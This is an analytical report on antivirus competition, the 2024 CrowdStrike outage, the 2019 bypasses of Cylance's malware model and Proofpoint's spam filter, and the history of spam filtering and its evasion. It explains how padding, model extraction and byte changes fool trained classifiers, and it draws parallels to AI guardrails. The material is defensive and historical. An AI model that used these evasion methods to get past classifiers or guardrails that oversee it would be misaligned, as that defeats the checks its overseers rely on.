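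AV-TEST rated Defender a "Top product" in every test from June 2020 until the CMA reported in 2022. Defender also scored 99% or 100% in each quarterly test by another laboratory, SE Labs, from the end of 2020. But the British consumer organisation Which? found that it raised too many false alarms, and other consumer reviewers complained that it lacked extras such as a password manager.

Kaspersky, the Russian antivirus company, complained to Russia's competition authority in 2016 and to the European Commission in 2017 about the way Microsoft promoted Defender. Its main objections were that an upgrade to Windows 10 could disable its product and turn on Defender instead, and that Microsoft gave vendors too little time to adapt their products to new versions of Windows. On 9 August 2017, Microsoft published a post on its Windows Defender blog entitled "Evolving our Windows approach to AV, thanks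 to partner feedback". Microsoft promised to start working with vendors earlier before each update and to let them show their own renewal notices, and Kaspersky dropped its complaints.

The complaints of 2006 and 2017 won the vendors better access and fairer notices. Neither removed Microsoft's security software from Windows.

### The mergers and what caused them

Over the same period, the independent vendors sold themselves to other companies or to each other.

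| Date | Buyer | What it bought | Main business of the company or unit sold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announced August 2010 | Intel | McAfee | Security products for homes and businesses |
| 2016 | Avast | AVG | Free consumer antivirus with paid upgrades |
| 2019 | Broadcom | Symantec's business unit | Security products for large organisations |
| January 2021 | NortonLifeLock | Avira | Free consumer antivirus with paid upgrades |
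| September 2022 (cleared) | NortonLifeLock | Avast, including AVG | Free consumer antivirus with paid upgrades |

NortonLifeLock is what remained of Symantec after the sale to Broadcom (ITPro, *NortonLifeLock and Avast merger could reduce competition, CMA warns*). It paid $8.6 billion for Avast (Reuters, *UK clears NortonLifeLock's acquisition of rival Avast*, 2022).

The table partly supports the view that Microsoft, by giving antivirus away, forced its competitors to merge. AVG, Avira and Avast all attracted users with a free product and then tried to sell them a better one, and a free product from Microsoft threatens that model most directly. One competitor told the CMA that Defender was likely to affect such companies more than those that only sold subscriptions. In its first, shorter review of the Avast deal, the CMA also concluded that Microsoft put more pressure on Avast than on Norton.

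The sales to Intel and Broadcom, both chipmakers, are harder to explain this way. Intel agreed to buy McAfee two years before Windows included full antivirus. A reader commenting on Schneier's *Intel Buys McAfee* (2010) asked, "Why does Intel want them?" Broadcom bought Symantec's business unit, which served large organisations that could not use a free consumer product as a substitute. Norton and Avast gave the CMA ordinary commercial reasons for their merger, including lower costs, complementary products and customers in more countries.

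Sales figures would help settle the question, but they are incomplete. The CMA's estimates for the UK in 2020, published as ranges to protect commercial secrets, show why it matters what one counts.

| Vendor | Share of consumer antivirus revenue | Share of installations |
|---|---|---|
| McAfee | 30–40% | 5–10% |
| NortonLifeLock | 30–40% | 5–10% |
| Avast | 10–20% | 20–30% |
| Microsoft Defender | Not counted (free) | 30–40% |

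Microsoft is absent from the revenue figures but may be the largest vendor by installations. The second column comes from Norton and Avast, who wanted the CMA to see Microsoft as a strong competitor. The CMA found no reliable source for market shares, and it rejected another set of figures that understated the two companies' installations by an order of magnitude. Microsoft's own data were good enough to show that the number of UK PCs protected only by Defender grew markedly between March 2019 and March 2022, but the CMA withheld the numbers.

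Defender could have spread to roughly a fifth of all PCs without taking customers from other vendors, because many PCs had no up-to-date antivirus. Microsoft estimated the share at 24% shortly after Windows 8 appeared (Rains, *Latest Security Intelligence Report Shows 24 Percent of PCs are Unprotected*), and McAfee's estimate was 17% of PC users worldwide (Computerworld, *McAfee’s AV study shows why Win8’s Defender is needed*, 2012).

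Paid antivirus did not collapse either. Between 2018 and 2021, UK revenue from paid consumer products grew while the number of paying customers fell slightly. Vendors increasingly bundled antivirus with other services, such as a virtual private network (which hides a user's internet traffic) or protection against identity theft. At the leading vendors, 80–90% of customers who had moved on to the full price renewed each year. So Microsoft's free product may have made new customers harder to find without driving away existing ones. That would give a vendor a good reason to buy a competitor for its customers, although the published figures cannot show that this motivated the mergers.

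Microsoft's bundling of Defender also helped the last merger get approved. The CMA's first review found a realistic prospect that the merger would substantially reduce competition. Its in-depth review, summarised in *Anticipated acquisition by NortonLifeLock inc. of Avast plc* (2022), confirmed that Norton, Avast and McAfee together had about three-quarters or more of paid UK supply. The CMA cleared the deal anyway, partly because McAfee and many smaller vendors remained, and partly because Microsoft exerted a "material competitive constraint" that was likely to grow. The CNMC, Spain's competition authority, also warned that market shares might exaggerate the two companies' strength because those shares left out products such as Defender.

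Some of the loss from a merger is hard to measure in market shares. A competitor told the CMA that Norton, Avast, AVG and Avira would have one research team instead of four, which could slow the detection of new threats. Oberheide and colleagues found that separate engines tend to miss different samples. If merged brands adopt the same engine, malware that evades one of them will evade the others too.

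### Newcomers and detection and response

Large organisations increasingly wanted to find intruders who had already got past their antivirus. Endpoint detection and response (EDR) products do this. A small program on each computer records events such as which programs start, what they change and which servers they contact, and sends the records to the vendor. Software and analysts then search the records for signs of an intrusion. For instance, a word processor opening a command window that contacts an unfamiliar server may be suspicious even if no file matches known malware. The customer can disconnect the affected computer from the network while someone investigates.

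CrowdStrike, founded in 2011, and SentinelOne, founded in 2013, built their businesses on this approach and won many corporate customers from the older vendors. Symantec was already planning similar services when Brian Dye declared antivirus "dead" in 2014, but it sold its enterprise unit in 2019, the year CrowdStrike went public. It is hard to say how many customers Symantec lost directly to CrowdStrike, and the CMA's figures do not help, since they cover only consumers and small businesses.

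Microsoft also entered this market, and by September 2017 it was offering a public preview of a new version of Windows Defender ATP, its detection and response service. CrowdStrike and SentinelOne still became large companies, even though Microsoft owned Windows. Business customers were willing to pay for a service that did more than the product they already had, much as consumers went on paying for bundles. Incumbents did well in the consumer market, where Microsoft gained a large share of home PCs and Norton's owner acquired much of the paid business, but newcomers took over a growing part of the business market from companies that had dominated it for decades.

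### The CrowdStrike outage of July 2024

On 19 July 2024 a faulty update from CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. This was less than 1% of all Windows machines, but CrowdStrike's customers included airlines, hospitals and banks, and many had installed its software on nearly every computer. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights. CrowdStrike withdrew the update in under an hour and a half, but many of the computers crashed again each time they started, and technicians had to repair them one at a time.

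The update contained new detection rules, which part of CrowdStrike's software read inside the kernel. An error there caused the software to read memory it should not have touched. Windows closes an ordinary program that does this, but when code in the kernel does it, Windows halts the whole computer to prevent further damage. PatchGuard did not prevent the crash because it stops other software from modifying the kernel's own code but still allows approved security products to run in the kernel.

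A vendor can reduce this risk by sending each update to a few computers first and waiting to see whether they fail. But waiting leaves everyone else without the new rules, and slow updates were one of the main weaknesses of the old signature scanners. The right delay depends on how fast attacks spread and how much damage a bad update could do. A customer can limit the damage by using two vendors on different groups of computers, but then has to run two systems.

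The outage also revived the 2006 argument. Microsoft has since begun developing ways for security products to run outside the kernel, where an error would be less likely to crash the computer. Competing vendors again have to ask whether their products will be able to monitor as much from there, and whether Microsoft's own product will have to follow the same rules.

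## Two machine-learning filters bypassed in 2019: Cylance and Proofpoint

Cylance, another newcomer to the business antivirus market, sold CylancePROTECT, which relied mainly on a trained model instead of signatures. BlackBerry bought the company for $1.4 billion. In July 2019 two researchers got most malware past the model by adding harmless text to the files. That September, two others described how they had copied an email filter made by Proofpoint, which screens email for organisations. Both products used trained classifiers, as most AI guardrails do, so they are a closer technical precedent than signature scanners.

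### A model for malware that nobody had seen

CylancePROTECT analysed a program file before it ran. It measured features such as the file's size, its internal structure, how random its bytes were and what text it contained. A neural network then combined these features into a score between −1,000 (most malicious) and +1,000 (most harmless). Ryan Permeh, Cylance's founder and chief scientist, said in Vice's *Researchers Easily Trick Cylance's AI-Based Antivirus Into Thinking Malware Is 'Goodware'* (2019) that the company had trained the engine on about a billion malicious and harmless files and retrained it roughly every six months. A new malicious program often shares features with older ones, so the model could flag it before any analyst had seen it. Customers also did not need constant signature updates.

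SE Labs' *Predictive Malware Response Test* (2018) supports the claim about new malware. The laboratory tested Cylance's May 2015 model, without updates, against prominent threats that appeared between February 2016 and November 2017. IT Security Guru (2018) lists nine, including WannaCry and NotPetya, with five variants of each. According to BlackBerry (2018), the model blocked all nine families and predated them by an average of 25 months. Nobody could have taken a signature from WannaCry in May 2015, two years before it appeared. By contrast, scanners in Marx's 2002 test missed most new Windows malware after six months without updates.

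Cylance commissioned the SE Labs test, and its sample of nine famous malware families was small. Most importantly, the test was static, because criminals had presumably not written that malware to evade Cylance's 2015 model.

### The bypass of July 2019

Skylight Cyber's *Cylance, I Kill You!* (2019) describes a test aimed specifically at Cylance's product. Adi Ashkenazy and Shahar Zini, who ran the Australian security firm, obtained a copy and studied how it worked. The product logged each file's score, and they worked out how to run the scoring component separately so they could test changes as often as they liked. Ashkenazy said in SearchSecurity's *Researchers fool Cylance AI antimalware with 'simple' bypass* that the project, including the write-up, took about a week.

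Ashkenazy and Zini noticed that Cylance kept a short list of exceptions for legitimate programs, including a popular online game, apparently because the model had wrongly flagged them. Disguising malware to match the game's exception looked too hard, since it would mean imitating thousands of features. But they guessed that Cylance had also retrained the model to accept the game, and that text from the game would now count strongly in any file's favour. They copied text from the game and attached it to malware, which ran exactly as before.

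Mimikatz, a password-stealing tool, went from a score of −852 to +999. The method worked on all ten of the most common malware programs of May 2019 and, after some refinement, on 340 of a larger sample of 384 (88.5%). Vice put the success rate at about 84%. Ashkenazy and Zini also ran some of the altered files on virtual machines protected by Cylance, which did not stop them.

BlackBerry (2019) replied three days after the researchers went public. It denied that the bypass was universal and said the technique defeated only one component of the product, in certain circumstances. The company added checks for tampering, adjusted the model to detect when a few features dominated the score, and removed the most easily manipulated features. It then asked SE Labs to try the same technique and some others on the new version. The new version blocked all the altered malware, according to BlackBerry's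 *Bypass Remediation Independently Validated* (2019), which does not give the number of samples. A day after that announcement, Skylight Cyber reported that the bypass still worked on the home edition.

The CERT Coordination Center, a US government-sponsored centre that publishes warnings about software flaws, was doubtful about the patch. Its *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019) reports that Cylance's own tests put the bypass's success rate at 50%, and adds that even at that rate an attacker would need little effort. The centre accepted that the patch should stop the published method but thought that the remaining features "almost certainly" left enough room for tampering. It based this on attacks against similar models in other fields, such as facial recognition, and knew of no public evidence on whether program files were harder to manipulate.

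### Why harmless text can outweigh malicious code

A simple trained filter gives each feature a weight and adds up the weights. Let *x*ᵢ be 1 if a file has feature *i* and 0 if it does not, and let *w*ᵢ be the weight of that feature, positive for signs of harmlessness and negative for signs of malice. The score is

$$S = \sum_i w_i x_i$$

and the filter blocks the file if *S* falls below a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0 and the features of a malicious program add up to −8. Its author may be unable to remove those features without breaking the program, but can easily add harmless text. If each added phrase is worth +0.1, eighty phrases bring the score up to the threshold and the file passes with its malicious code intact. With a signature, one match is enough to block a file, and nothing added elsewhere cancels it.

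Adding up evidence makes sense as long as attackers don't choose the evidence. Text from a popular game normally suggests that a file is safe, because malware authors rarely have a reason to include it, but they gain one once they know that the filter counts it in the file's favor. Spammers had exploited the same weakness years earlier by padding their messages with innocent words.

Skylight Cyber found that Cylance's network reduced each file to 7,000 numbers and put them through three rounds of weighted sums rather than just one, with a function after each round that squeezed extreme values. Such a network could in principle learn to flag code that steals passwords no matter how much text from a game was added to the file. But it would have to learn this from examples, and ordinary collections of malware presumably contain few files padded this way.

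A vendor can create such examples and add them to the training data, a method called adversarial training. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System to Transferable* (Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues, 2025) measured how this affects the accuracy of Magika, a Google model that identifies file types. Training it to withstand changes to 10 bytes of a file lowered its accuracy on ordinary files from 99% to 97%, and training against 15-byte changes lowered it to below 90%. In both cases, attacks that changed more bytes than the training had allowed for still succeeded nearly every time.

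Removing the features that are easiest to fake, as Cylance did, also has a drawback, because text is useful evidence in files nobody has tampered with. A more drastic option is to let nothing count in a file's favour, so that padding can never make it look safer. The filter would then lose its evidence that unusual but legitimate programs are harmless, and would raise more false alarms. Cylance had apparently favoured the game to avoid such false alarms. Ashkenazy therefore doubted that the company could remove the bias without more false alarms or lower accuracy, while Permeh expected retraining to be quick.

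Skylight Cyber and the CERT Coordination Center both recommended combining machine learning with older methods such as signatures. CylancePROTECT already had some signatures and fixed rules, according to Permeh, but the model took precedence over them. If a signature can overrule the model, padding no longer gets known malware past the product. However, the vendor then has to maintain several detection systems, and the product loses the infrequent updates and low use of computing power that had helped to sell it.

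Neither recommendation was to abandon trained models. Skylight Cyber wanted to keep them for unknown files. It credited Cylance with recognising a copy of Mimikatz after a one-byte change that Skylight said got the file past more than half of competing products. Skylight also thought finding a bias in a model was harder than getting past a simple signature.

### Copying Proofpoint's filter

Proofpoint's filter wrote its spam scores into each message's headers, the technical lines that mail programs normally hide. Customers used the scores to see how the filter had rated a message. Proofpoint's *Response to CVE-2019-20634* (2020) explains how outsiders could sometimes obtain them too. If someone wrote to an address that did not exist, the filter might score the message and pass it to the customer's mail server, which returned it to the sender with the scores included.

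Will Pearce and Nick Landers, of the firm Silent Break Security, collected messages that Proofpoint had scored and trained a model to predict the scores. They could then use this copy to learn which wording earned a better score, and send only the finished message through the real filter. They presented the work at a security conference, then published their code in *Proofpoint Functional Extraction* (2019). MITRE's *ATLAS* (2020), a catalogue of attacks on AI systems, records that they used what they learned to get past the live filter. NIST's *CVE-2019-20634 Detail* (2020) lists the problem among known software vulnerabilities.

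Researchers call this kind of copying model extraction. In principle it works on any filter that will classify enough of an attacker's examples, but it is much faster when the filter returns scores instead of plain verdicts. If an attacker rewords a blocked message and the filter blocks it again, the attacker can't tell from the verdict whether the rewording helped, but a score might show that it moved the message halfway to the threshold. Cylance's log helped Ashkenazy and Zini in the same way, and an AI guardrail that returns a numerical risk score with each decision would help an attacker too.

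Proofpoint rated the severity low, at 3.7 out of 10. The engine that Pearce and Landers copied looked only for spam, not malware, and the company updated its spam rules every five minutes. The great majority of customers also used a newer engine that adjusted its scoring continuously and separately for each recipient. A copy becomes less accurate as the original changes, but a spammer may need it for only one mailing, and a new rule helps Proofpoint only if it affects the wording that the spammer relies on. Neither Proofpoint nor NIST gives a success rate, so it is hard to say how much the copy would have helped spammers in practice.

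Proofpoint advised customers to reject mail for non-existent addresses before it reached their servers, which stops the revealing replies and takes little work beyond setup. Customers could also remove the scores from the headers. Proofpoint said this would not weaken the filter, but administrators would lose information that helps them see why it blocked a message.

Hiding the scores slows copying but does not prevent it, because an attacker can still see which messages get through. Knowing a model's features can also be enough to evade it. In 2021, according to MITRE, Kaspersky researchers evaded one of the company's own malware models with most of their altered files, without access to the model itself. A vendor that runs its filter as an online service can limit how many items each account submits and look for signs of probing. Strict limits may hinder large customers, though, and a vendor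 cannot impose them on software that runs entirely on the attacker's computer.

MITRE classes the Cylance and Proofpoint cases as exercises by researchers rather than incidents, so neither is evidence that criminals used these methods. One common explanation for why criminals wouldn't use them, which Nasr and colleagues repeat, is that they usually have an easier way to achieve the same thing. For malware, one easier way was a crypting service.

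### One model for every customer

Cylance supplied the same model to many customers, so Ashkenazy and Zini could develop their bypass on one copy and expect it to work on the others. Signature scanners have this weakness too, but their makers can replace a signature within hours. Ashkenazy told SearchSecurity that properly correcting Cylance's model would mean choosing features differently, retraining, and checking the results rigorously. A shared model also helps the defender, because one repair can reach every customer at once. Cylance had fixed the version on its own servers within three days of the disclosure.

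Gmail later had a more extreme form of the problem. It used Magika to choose which specialised malware scanner examined an attachment, and Google had published the same model for anyone to download. Nasr and colleagues, who worked with Gmail's permission, could therefore calculate which bytes to change. Changing 13 bytes made Magika misidentify 90% of files in seven common formats, and the files still worked. They also sent a malicious PDF through Gmail itself, though they had to get around several other checks.

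A vendor can run a model that attackers cannot obtain, or even a different one for each customer, but this protects customers less than one might expect because models trained on similar data tend to share weaknesses. Nasr and colleagues retrained Magika from a different random starting point. An attack that changed 10 bytes, developed on one version, fooled the other only 35% of the time, compared with about 90% for a direct attack. But an attacker can train several versions and look for changes that fool all of them, and the success rate then climbed back towards that of a direct attack. The vendor also has to train each version and check it for false alarms.

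Google adopted a defence in which Gmail scrambles a file's bytes with a secret key before Magika reads them. Google trained the model on bytes scrambled the same way. An attacker without the key cannot easily build a close copy of the model. Even one with the resources to train hundreds of substitute models had to change 50 bytes to succeed 20% of the time. The scrambling adds less than a microsecond per file, but a more thorough version lowered accuracy sharply. An attacker who stole the model and key could still defeat the defence, and one who sent Gmail enough test files might too.

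Nasr and colleagues did not know whether scrambling would work for harder tasks, where the patterns are subtler. It would probably work poorly for AI guardrails. File types differ so much that a model can still tell them apart after light scrambling, but a guardrail has to recognise what a sentence means, and is often adapted from a language model trained on ordinary text.

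## Spam filters and how bulk spam was contained

About fifteen years before the Cylance bypass, spammers were padding their messages with innocent words to get past filters that scored a message by its words. Those filters proved easy to fool, yet users of large email providers now see little bulk spam. Much of the improvement came from using information about the sender, which a spammer cannot change as easily as the message. The thin profits of spamming also helped.

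### How a word-probability filter works

Many early filters relied on handwritten rules, such as blocking any message with a subject line in capitals. In *A Bayesian Approach to Filtering Junk E-Mail*, Sahami, Dumais and colleagues (1998) objected that such rules had to be rewritten as spam changed and usually gave only a yes or no. They wanted a probability, so that the filter could block only messages that were almost certainly junk. Their filter learned from mail that a user had already sorted, and it blocked a message only if the estimated probability of junk was above 99.9%.

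The programmer Paul Graham made a simpler version popular. The filter that Graham (2002), in *A Plan for Spam*, describes works in four steps:

1. Collect about 4,000 spam messages and 4,000 legitimate ones.
2. For each word, compare how often it occurs in the two collections and work out *p*, the probability that a message containing it is spam. Graham counted every occurrence in legitimate mail twice, to reduce false positives, and kept *p* between 0.01 and 0.99.
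3. When a new message arrives, pick the fifteen words whose *p* is furthest from 0.5.
4. Combine their probabilities into one, *P*, and treat the message as spam if *P* is above 0.9.

The formula for the last step is

$$P = \frac{\prod p_i}{\prod p_i + \prod (1-p_i)}$$

where *p*ᵢ is the spam probability of the *i*-th word and ∏ means that the filter multiplies the values for all the words together. The formula follows from Bayes' rule if half of all mail is spam and each word occurs independently of the others.

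Suppose a message has four telling words, with probabilities of 0.99, 0.95, 0.9 and 0.2. The product of the *p*ᵢ is 0.16929 and the product of the (1 − *p*ᵢ) is 0.00004, so *P* is 0.9998. The reason is easier to see with odds. A probability of 0.99 is odds of 99 to 1, and the other three words have odds of 19, 9 and 0.25 to 1. Multiplying all four gives odds of about 4,232 to 1 that the message is spam.

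Words are not independent of each other. "Special" and "offers" often occur together, so the formula counts much of the same evidence twice and gives probabilities too close to 0 or 1. For this reason, Sahami and colleagues doubted that their filter's probabilities were accurate, but they found that the 99.9% threshold worked reasonably well anyway. Graham noticed that few messages scored near the middle, so the exact threshold hardly mattered.

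Graham reported that his filter missed fewer than 5 in 1,000 spams, with no false positives. He had trained and tested it on his own mail, and he thought everyone's filter should be trained on their own mail. He often received messages about the programming language Lisp and never any spam that mentioned it, so the filter treated the word as strong evidence that a message was legitimate. Sahami and colleagues also tested their filter on one user's incoming mail, for a week. It caught 36 of 45 junk messages (80%) and wrongly flagged 3 of 177 legitimate ones, including a piece of spam that somebody had forwarded with a comment.

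### Padding spam with innocent words

A word with a spam probability of 0.02 has odds of 1 to 49, so each such word that a spammer adds divides the message's odds of being spam by 49. In the example above, one innocent word lowers *P* from 0.9998 to 0.989. A second lowers it to 0.64, which is below Graham's threshold, and a third lowers it to about 0.035, even though the message still contains the full sales pitch. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so the filter becomes the weighted sum that explains the Cylance bypass.

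Graham had seen this happen by accident. One spam got through because it mentioned several programming languages and the name Morris, which was also a friend's name. Graham was not very worried, because the same words would have been neutral for most other people and a spammer could not know every recipient's vocabulary. Virus Bulletin's *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (2006) describes a proposed defence based on the same idea, where the filter treats common words as neutral because an attacker can guess them.

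A large mail provider may not have enough sorted mail from each user to train a personal filter. This was true of the Hotmail data that Lowd and Meek used in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters* (2005). They trained two shared filters on 500,000 messages that volunteers had labelled. One was a naive Bayes filter, described above. The other used maximum entropy, which sets all the word weights jointly to separate spam from legitimate mail as well as possible. They then measured how many words a spammer would have to add to get half of the blocked spam through.

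Adding random dictionary words to a spam message made the filter more likely to catch it, because so many spammers had already tried this that unusual words had become a sign of spam. Words that were common in news reports or online discussions but rare in spam worked much better, and spammers could find them without testing the filter. A spammer with an account behind the filter could do even better by sending test messages to that account and seeing which ones arrived.

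| How the spammer chose the words | Naive Bayes | Maximum entropy |
|---|---|---|
| From public text, with no tests | 112 words | 149 words |
| Quick search | 59 words (about 3,100 tests) | 20 words (about 4,300 tests) |
| Thorough search | 29 words (about 62,000 tests) | 9 words (about 69,000 tests) |

The maximum-entropy filter missed 31% less spam than the other filter when nobody was attacking it, but it was much easier to fool once the spammer could run tests. It gave some words very large weights, and a spammer who found those words needed only a few of them. A buyer comparing the two filters on a static test would have chosen the one that was easier to fool. Both filters were set to block 10% of legitimate mail, although part of that figure reflects volunteers' labelling mistakes. When set to block 5%, the filters were even more vulnerable.

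Lowd and Meek found that when spam was padded with words typical of legitimate email, between 63% and almost 100% of what their two filters had previously blocked got through. Frequent retraining was the only remedy they found effective. After retraining on padded spam, both filters blocked about as much as before, because words that spammers overuse stop counting as signs of legitimate email. But the simulated spammer kept using the old words after the filters were retrained. In practice, the outcome depends on whether defenders retrain faster than spammers find new words, and Lowd and Meek could only "assume (and hope!)" that they would.

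Retraining also gives attackers a way to influence the filter. They can send messages full of ordinary words so that the filter learns to associate those words with spam and blocks legitimate mail. Nelson and colleagues found in 2008 that an attacker who controlled 1% of the training messages could make the SpamBayes spam filter unusable. A well-informed attacker could also keep a particular email out of the victim's inbox 90% of the time. One of the two defences they tried greatly reduced the damage from the broader attack.

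In *Adversarial Classification* (2004), Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues tried to build the spammer's reaction into the filter. They treated filtering as a game in which each change to a message leaves the spammer somewhat worse off. The spammer makes the changes that get the message through with the smallest loss, provided that loss is less than the message is worth. When a message looks innocent, the filter calculates which spam messages a rational spammer would have changed into that exact message, and adds their probabilities when estimating how likely it is to be spam.

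On a collection with 481 spam messages, an ordinary filter missed 94. When the spammer could add up to twenty words to each message, the same filter missed all 481. The filter adjusted to anticipate the spammer missed 93 and blocked no legitimate mail. Lowd and Meek pointed out that these results depend on a spammer who knows everything about the original filter and nothing about the adjustment. Dalvi and colleagues also let the two sides take turns, and the game never stabilized. Good words lost their value once spammers used them, so spammers dropped them, and the filter then began to treat them as innocent again.

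### Evidence that the spammer does not write

Even the 1998 filter worked better with information from outside the text. In one test, using only the words, it caught 94.3% of junk and let through 93.4% of legitimate mail. Adding a few dozen typical phrases, such as "FREE!", hardly changed these results. Sahami and colleagues then added about twenty other features, including the type of address the sender used and whether the message had arrived at night. With these, the filter caught 98.3% of the junk and blocked no legitimate mail, though the test contained only 251 messages. Graham also included the headers, and guessed that spammers would find their sending infrastructure harder to disguise than their text.

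Blocklists identify sources of spam by the internet address of the sending machine, which a receiving mail server can detect even if the message gives a false origin. Blocklist operators set up decoy mailboxes that nobody uses, record the addresses of machines that send mail to them, and share the list with mail servers, which can then refuse a message before scanning its contents. Spammers responded by sending through botnets, which are networks of computers that criminals have infected and can control remotely. A botnet supplies thousands of new addresses, and each works until a blocklist adds it.

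In spring 2008 researchers infiltrated Storm, one of the largest botnets, and could see how quickly its computers were blocklisted. Of about 41,000 infected computers that reported back on their deliveries, 81% appeared on one particular blocklist at some point. Most of these were already listed before the researchers saw them receive any orders to send spam. Half of the rest were added within an hour and a half. Most of the domains that Storm targeted accepted less mail from a computer after it was listed, although many small domains seemed to have no effective protection.

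Blocking by address can also stop mail from people who have done nothing wrong. One address on a university network in North Carolina was shared by 19 infected computers, and blocking it could have stopped mail from everyone else who used it. Reputation systems, which are less crude, score each sender on past behaviour, such as how much mail it sends, how many of its recipients exist and how often people complain. A server can then accept mail slowly from senders with no history and refuse it from those with a bad one.

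Much of the information about complaints comes from users. Graham proposed a second delete button for spam in 2002, and the "report spam" button is now standard. The button is most useful to providers with many mailboxes. If a spammer sends an offer to ten million Gmail accounts and one in a thousand of the first 100,000 recipients reports it, Google has 100 complaints with 99% of the messages still to come. It can then block the rest and remove unopened copies. A company that filters mail for 500 employees might receive no complaints about the same campaign. Spammers have tried to distort these signals by opening their own accounts and marking their spam as legitimate.

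The researchers who had infiltrated the Storm botnet added test accounts to its mailing lists. About one pharmacy advertisement in 15,000 reached the inbox at Gmail, one in 58,000 at Yahoo, and none at Hotmail. A commercial filter at the researchers' own department let through about one in 760. These results show how little of a large campaign got through at the big providers by 2008, but one campaign over a few weeks is not enough to rank the filters.

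An AI developer can likewise judge an account by its record, but usually knows much less about whoever wrote a web page that an agent opens.

### Sender authentication and the bulk-sender rules

Reputation is of little use if spammers can borrow someone else's. The original email system let a sender put any address in the "From" line, so a criminal could write as a bank. Three standards, introduced over roughly a decade from the mid-2000s, deal with this:

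- SPF (Sender Policy Framework) lets the owner of a domain, such as example.com, publish a list of the servers that may send its mail. The receiving server checks whether the message came from one of them.
- DKIM (DomainKeys Identified Mail) adds a cryptographic signature to each message. The receiving server checks it against a key that the domain's owner has published, and can tell whether anyone has altered the signed parts on the way.
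- DMARC (Domain-based Message Authentication, Reporting and Conformance) connects these checks to the address that the recipient sees. A message passes only if SPF or DKIM succeeds for a domain that matches the "From" line. The owner also publishes a request to deliver, quarantine or reject messages that fail.

Without the matching step in DMARC, a fraudster could pass SPF with their own domain and still show the reader the bank's address.

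Authentication also fails for some legitimate mail. A forwarded message arrives from a server that is not on the original sender's SPF list, and a mailing list that adds a footer invalidates the DKIM signature. In 2014, Yahoo began asking other providers to reject unauthenticated mail from its domain, and many mailing lists stopped working properly for Yahoo users. Partly because of such problems, many domain owners either published no DMARC policy or used it to request no action against mail that failed the checks.

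Google and Yahoo used their size to make bulk senders authenticate their mail, requiring SPF, DKIM and DMARC from February 2024. Google defined bulk senders as those sending about 5,000 or more messages a day to personal Gmail accounts. Marketing mail also had to include a one-click way to unsubscribe, and senders had to keep the share of messages that recipients reported as spam below 0.3%. Microsoft introduced similar authentication rules for large senders to its consumer mailboxes in May 2025. In November 2025 Google began enforcing its own rules more strictly, temporarily or permanently rejecting mail that did not comply.

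Google reported that its users received 265 billion fewer unauthenticated messages in 2024, a fall of 65%. This measures compliance rather than spam, since many of those messages presumably came from legitimate businesses that then set up authentication. A spammer can also comply by registering a domain and signing every message correctly, but complaints then count against that domain, and the spammer has to buy another and build its reputation from nothing. The complaint limit applies regardless of a message's wording, so padding a message with innocent text does not help a spammer meet it.

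The rules also required only a minimal DMARC policy, under which a domain's owner may ask receivers to take no action against forged emails. This made it easy for businesses to comply, but it let them decide whether to adopt stronger protection.

### What a spam message earns

A spammer needs the average message to earn more than it costs to send. Let *q* be the share of messages that reach an inbox, *r* the share of those that lead to a sale, *m* the spammer's profit on each sale before sending costs, and *c* the cost of sending one message. Spamming pays only if

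$$q \times r \times m > c$$

A filter lowers *q*. It can also lower *r*, as Graham predicted, because a spammer who has to avoid exciting sales language will persuade fewer people. Blocklists and authentication raise *c*, since the spammer has to keep replacing computers and domains.

The researchers who infiltrated Storm estimated what spam earned by replacing the links in some of its messages with links to copies of the advertised sites. The copies sold nothing and collected no card numbers. Over 26 days, Storm sent about 348 million of the altered pharmacy advertisements. Receiving servers accepted roughly a quarter of them, and 10,522 people visited the site. Of those visitors, 28 tried to buy something, or about one for every 12 million messages sent. Their purchases would have totaled $2,732.

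This is less than $8 of revenue per million messages, while the going rate for hiring someone to send a million was a little under $80, so a customer of such a service would have lost money. The researchers suspected that Storm's operators ran the pharmacy campaign themselves and so paid almost nothing per message. Having observed only about 1.5% of the botnet, the researchers estimated that the whole campaign could bring in about $3.5 million a year. The estimate is rough because it rests on 28 sales, and they warned against applying it to other campaigns. Still, they concluded that profit margins might be small enough for new defences to hurt spammers.

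One attempt to raise spammers' costs came in November 2008, when internet providers cut off McColo, a California hosting company that housed the computers controlling several of the largest botnets. The infected machines could no longer receive instructions, and spam worldwide fell by between half and three-quarters almost overnight. It returned to roughly its earlier level by the following spring, because the botnets' operators found other hosts or built new botnets.

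In *Click Trajectories* (2011), Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues looked for something that spammers would find harder to replace. They gathered three months of spam, traced the domains and servers behind the advertised shops, and made more than 100 purchases to see which banks processed the payments. A handful of banks processed payments for 95% of the medicines, counterfeit goods and software advertised in spam. Virus Bulletin's *95% of spam monetized through three banks* (2011) puts the number at three, in Azerbaijan, Latvia and St Kitts and Nevis, and adds that, because of the cost, spammers seldom changed banks. A new domain costs a few dollars, but a shop that loses its bank may be unable to take card payments for weeks.

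Owners of counterfeited brands later made test purchases in the same way and reported the merchant accounts to the card networks, and some spam-advertised shops could no longer take cards. It is hard to say how much this contributed to the sharp fall in spam around 2011, because SpamIt, a large programme that paid spammers commission on pharmacy sales, had closed in late 2010, and Microsoft led an operation that shut down the Rustock botnet in March 2011. Virus Bulletin had warned that closing the banks would not end spam, since spammers had recovered from major setbacks before and much spam did not sell anything directly.

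Rao and Reiley's *The Economics of Spam* (2012) estimated that spam cost American firms and consumers almost $20 billion a year, while spammers and the merchants they advertised took in about $200 million worldwide. That is around $100 of cost for every dollar of revenue, and the true ratio was probably higher because the cost figure covers only one country. Others had put the cost at $50 billion. Rao and Reiley noted that the cost would have been much higher without private spending on filters, so filtering was worthwhile even though it had not stopped people from sending spam.

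### Where spam stands, and why targeted fraud persists

Spam made up close to nine-tenths of all email around 2009. By 2024 and 2025 it was a little under half, according to Kaspersky's yearly counts. Senders still produce an enormous amount of spam, but recipients see very little of it. Google says Gmail blocks more than 99.9% of spam, phishing and malware, and stops nearly 15 billion unwanted messages a day. Even at that rate, up to 15 million a day might get through. The percentage also depends heavily on the easiest cases, since a provider can block millions of copies of one crude advertisement and count each as a success.

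Targeted fraud differs from bulk spam because the attacker sends few messages. In business email compromise, a criminal poses as a manager or supplier and asks an employee to pay an invoice or change the bank details on file. The message may contain no link, attachment or wording typical of spam. It might say only that the supplier has moved to a new bank and give the new account number. Nobody else receives the same message, so a filter has no earlier complaints to learn from.

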